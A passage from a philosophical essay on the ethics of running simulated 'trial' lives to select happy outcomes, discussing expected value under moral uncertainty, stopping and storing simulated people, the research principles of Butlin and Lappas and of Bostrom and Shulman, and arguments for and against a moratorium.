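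These limits are too generous for most simulators, because they assume that only the trials' consciousness is in doubt. If the simulator runs the same program on the same machine both times, the final runs' consciousness is equally in doubt, and the expected value is −4,000c, which is never positive. So a low c helps only if the trials differ from the final runs in some way that matters to consciousness, for example because they are rougher or use different hardware.

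The averages also don't show what will probably happen. At c = 0.7, the expected value is +200, but there is a 70% chance that the trials are conscious and the procedure's value is −4,000, and a 30% chance that they aren't and its value is +10,000. A simulator who follows the formula will run the trials while believing they will probably do more harm than good. That can be reasonable with money, when the same person gets the winnings and pays for the losses. Here the 800 bear the losses and get nothing if the gamble succeeds.

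Someone who believes that people have a right not to be used like this will reject the calculation, because it lets 200 people's happiness cancel the claims of 800 others. If the bad lives include torture, anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture will reject it too. People who accept the asymmetry or a person-affecting view can use the probabilities, but they have to leave out the 10,000. For them, any chance of consciousness counts against the trials, though a small chance doesn't count for much. At c = 0.001, the expected harm is 24, which is less than one bad life, and a benefit to people who already exist could outweigh it.

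A simulator who can't decide between these theories could average them. Giving equal weight to total utilitarianism and the asymmetry results in 5,000 − 19,000c, which is positive when c is below 0.26, the same limit as when suffering counts double. But the theory with the biggest numbers has the most influence on an average. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under some ways of handling moral uncertainty, we should spend everything on creating minds that are extremely good at being happy, even if we think this is unlikely to be the best use of our resources. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for the people who would lose out.

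### Stopping, storing and making amends

A trial that runs to the end doesn't kill the people in it, because they die when they would have died anyway. But stopping a life early might be like killing. Butlin and Lappas list among the open questions about conscious AI whether destroying such a system is like killing an animal, and how to regard switching it off temporarily or copying it.

On one common view, death is bad because of what it takes away. Stopping a bad life early would then be a mercy, but stopping a good life that started badly would be a very serious harm. A simulator who can't yet tell the two apart would kill some people who would have had good lives while sparing others bad ones. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the possibility that death is bad in itself, beyond the life it cuts off. If each early stop did another 10 points of harm, stopping 800 bad lives would add 8,000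 points. Stopping each one a quarter of the way through would still be better than letting it run, because the rest of the life is worth −22.5 points.

Selecting simulated lives by how they turn out doesn't take into account whether the person wants to go on living. A woman with a painful life may want to see her daughter grow up, even if the simulator correctly predicts that her remaining years will contain more bad than good. Someone who believes in rights will say that ending her simulation without her consent is killing, as it would be if a doctor ended a patient's life without consent.

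Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, asks the same question about our own universe, which might be a simulation that someone could shut down. He points out that a universe that escapes shutdown will still have a last generation, whose lives and projects will also end too soon. If the future would contain more bad than good, a shutdown might be an improvement. But he warns that choosing a shutdown too early could itself be a moral catastrophe.

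Storing people instead of deleting them makes the decision less final. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced AI systems to bring them back later and improve their lives. They suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running the systems on this. Ideally, they would save each system's full state when it stops. If that is too expensive, they would keep the starting point and the inputs, so that someone could recompute the final state.

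Saving only the starting state would take fewer resources, but it would be terrible for trial lives. To get back the woman it stopped at twenty, the simulator would have to compute her first twenty years again, and if trials are conscious, she would go through them all again. It needs to save her as she was when it stopped her. Even then, storage only keeps open the possibility of helping her. Bostrom and Shulman compare waking up as a digital copy with waking from a coma, and like a patient who is never woken, she would gain nothing from being stored if nobody ever ran her again.

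Suppose the simulator wakes the 800 people it discarded and gives each of them another stretch of life, in better conditions, worth +50. Their lives, which were worth −30 each, are then worth +20 overall, and the total, including the 200 good trials, comes to +26,000. This takes 800 more lifetimes of computing, while running the good lives again takes only 200. But even a simulator that can run only 200 more lifetimes should use them for the people it has harmed. Continuing 200 of the discarded lives adds 10,000, the same as running the good ones again, and it benefits people who have so far had only bad lives. If repeating a life adds no value, only continuing the discarded lives does any good.

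A promise to continue everyone would also change whether starting the trials is wrong on some views. Each person's whole life would be worth having, so creating them would no longer be wrong on a person-affecting view or under the asymmetry. A negative utilitarian would still object, because the suffering still happens. So would someone who thinks we can wrong people without making them worse off. We don't normally allow someone to break a stranger's leg, even if he intends to pay generous damages.

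But the promise leaves very little selection, because everyone exists and goes on existing until their life is good. A simulator that can provide conditions worth +50 to people who have just been through a miserable life could presumably have provided them from birth, which would have made the trials unnecessary.

### Rules for creating minds

Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for research on conscious AI, intended for organisations to adopt voluntarily at the present stage of development. The principles cover the aims of the research, when to build systems that may be conscious, how gradually to proceed, what to publish, and how to talk to the public. The second principle, which matters most here, is that an organisation should develop conscious systems only if this will contribute significantly to preventing the mistreatment of such systems, or to understanding the benefits and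 risks of consciousness in AI, and only with effective measures to minimise suffering.

A simulator that runs trials to create happy people fails the first part of this test, since that isn't one of the permitted aims. Butlin and Lappas allow that other aims might become acceptable later. But they think running systems that are likely to be conscious on a large scale is very unlikely to be justified without compelling evidence of enormous benefits, and that we should be sceptical of promises of such benefits.

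They suggest borrowing from the rules for experiments on people and animals. Research on people usually requires consent, which a simulated newborn can't give. Research on animals follows the "three Rs": replace the animals with something that can't suffer, reduce their number, and refine the experiment to hurt them less. Replacement would mean using a model too rough to be conscious, and refinement would mean stopping bad lives early or removing the worst pain. Reduction is less useful than it sounds, because a simulator that tried 100 candidates instead of 1,000 would still run four bad lives for every good one it found.

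Butlin and Lappas want organisations to move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, assessing them at several stages and consulting outside experts. They say an organisation that discovers it has built a conscious system by accident should generally pause. If the simulator makes that discovery when its 1,000 people are thirty years old, pausing stops the suffering immediately, but it also suspends them in the middle of their lives, and somebody has to decide which of them to wake. Butlin and Lappas also advise against publishing the full technical details of a conscious system, because others might copy it and mistreat the copies, for example by running trial lives carelessly.

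Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively propose more direct standards for how the lives should go. Creators should try to avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created, because a creator could otherwise design people to be grateful for their misery. Digital minds should spend an overwhelming share of their time above the zero point, and no time far below it. Nobody should create suffering minds for entertainment.

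Each of the simulator's candidates has an 80% chance of a bad life, so the trials break the first of these rules regardless of how the lives turn out. The rule about the zero point would also exclude Anna and Clara, although Anna's life had a good total and Clara's had a good ending. A simulator who followed it would have to design lives that can't go far below zero, instead of running lives to see whether they do.

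Bostrom and Shulman make an exception for some limited harms to simulated characters, if it would be permissible to treat humans or animals the same way in similar circumstances. Trial lives seem unlikely to qualify, because nobody would allow an experimenter to raise 1,000 children in conditions that make most of them miserable in order to find the 200 who turn out happy. Bostrom and Shulman also expect the exceptions to be narrower for digital minds, because it may be easier to design those minds to do what we want without suffering.

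Present practice falls far short of these standards. Bostrom and Shulman say that current AI training methods would be extremely unethical if used on humans, partly because developers frequently delete one version of a system and replace it with another. They don't claim to know that anyone suffers from this. But a developer who trained many versions of a conscious system and kept only the best would be running trial lives.

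### Permitting some suffering, or banning trials

The best reason to allow simulations that contain some suffering is that they might prevent much more. Saad describes simulating many versions of the twenty-first century to see how often nuclear war breaks out, or testing a path for civilization before committing to it. He also imagines a simulation that leads to a psychological treatment that reduces suffering by 1% for trillions of people. The 24,000 points of misery in our batch would be tiny by comparison. Knowing too little about conscious machines could also be worse than experimenting on a few of them. Butlin and Lappas give the example of the Perceiver, an AI design whose developers unintentionally included some elements of a global workspace, a structure that one leading theory links to consciousness.

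A version of Arbital's *Mindcrime* article on LessWrong includes two further proposals. The more careful one is to build an AI that can help us understand consciousness while running relatively few possible people, keeping them all happy or at least free of suffering, and storing them afterwards. The more ruthless one is to ignore mind crime until civilization has spread to other stars, because the harm before then is small compared with what is at stake. If a trillion future lives would be worth +50 each, raising their chance of existing by one in a billion is worth 50,000, about twice the misery of all 800 bad trials. But the same reasoning would excuse almost anything, provided someone could claim that it raised the chance of such a future by one in a billion.

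These arguments also support outcome selection less strongly than they support research. The treatment for suffering would help people who exist or will exist regardless of what the simulator does, so even a person-affecting view can count that benefit. A happy life found by a trial benefits only the person who lives it, and not creating that person would not have harmed them. Some of Saad's examples require no suffering, such as replacing painful animal experiments with simulated animals that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences.

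The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness, because such research could help careless or cruel people create minds that suffer. Saad gives some of the best reasons for a ban, though he doesn't endorse one. Researchers who want to know how often something happens will run a simulation many times, and if it contains suffering minds, each run will repeat the suffering. They may also find it hard to turn down a run that would help their careers when the risk looks tiny. If each of 100 projects had an independent 1% chance of creating miserable people, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did.

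Butlin and Lappas reject the moratorium. They argue that we may create conscious systems by accident if nobody studies the subject, and that the research could teach us how to design useful systems that aren't conscious, or how to recognise suffering in those that are. This seems a good reply to a ban on all such research, but not to a ban on trial lives. A law could forbid running a detailed human life to see whether it is worth repeating, and still allow small experiments on detecting pain. If the trials turned out not to be conscious, the ban would have prevented 200 good lives for no reason. A total utilitarian would count that as a real loss, but someone who accepts the asymmetry would not.

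Shulman and Bostrom observe that avoiding extreme misery is important on many moral views, and they think any policy that people with different values could agree on should include measures against producing it cheaply. But people may not agree on such a policy in time. Saad puts the chance that large simulations containing conscious minds become feasible within a century at about 60%, if technological progress continues. If they do, he thinks there is a 60% chance that people will intentionally run them on a large scale and a 40% chance that people will do so without realizing that anyone inside is conscious, though both could happen. He puts the chance of a universal ban at about 5%.

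Enforcing one would also mean looking inside private computers, since a thousand miserable lives might fit in a single building. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector with full access to the machine. It would report any crime it found, then discard its memories of the visit to protect the owner's privacy. If the inspector were conscious, losing those memories would be roughly like a simulated person being rewound, and the hours it lost would have been bad ones whenever it had found a crime.
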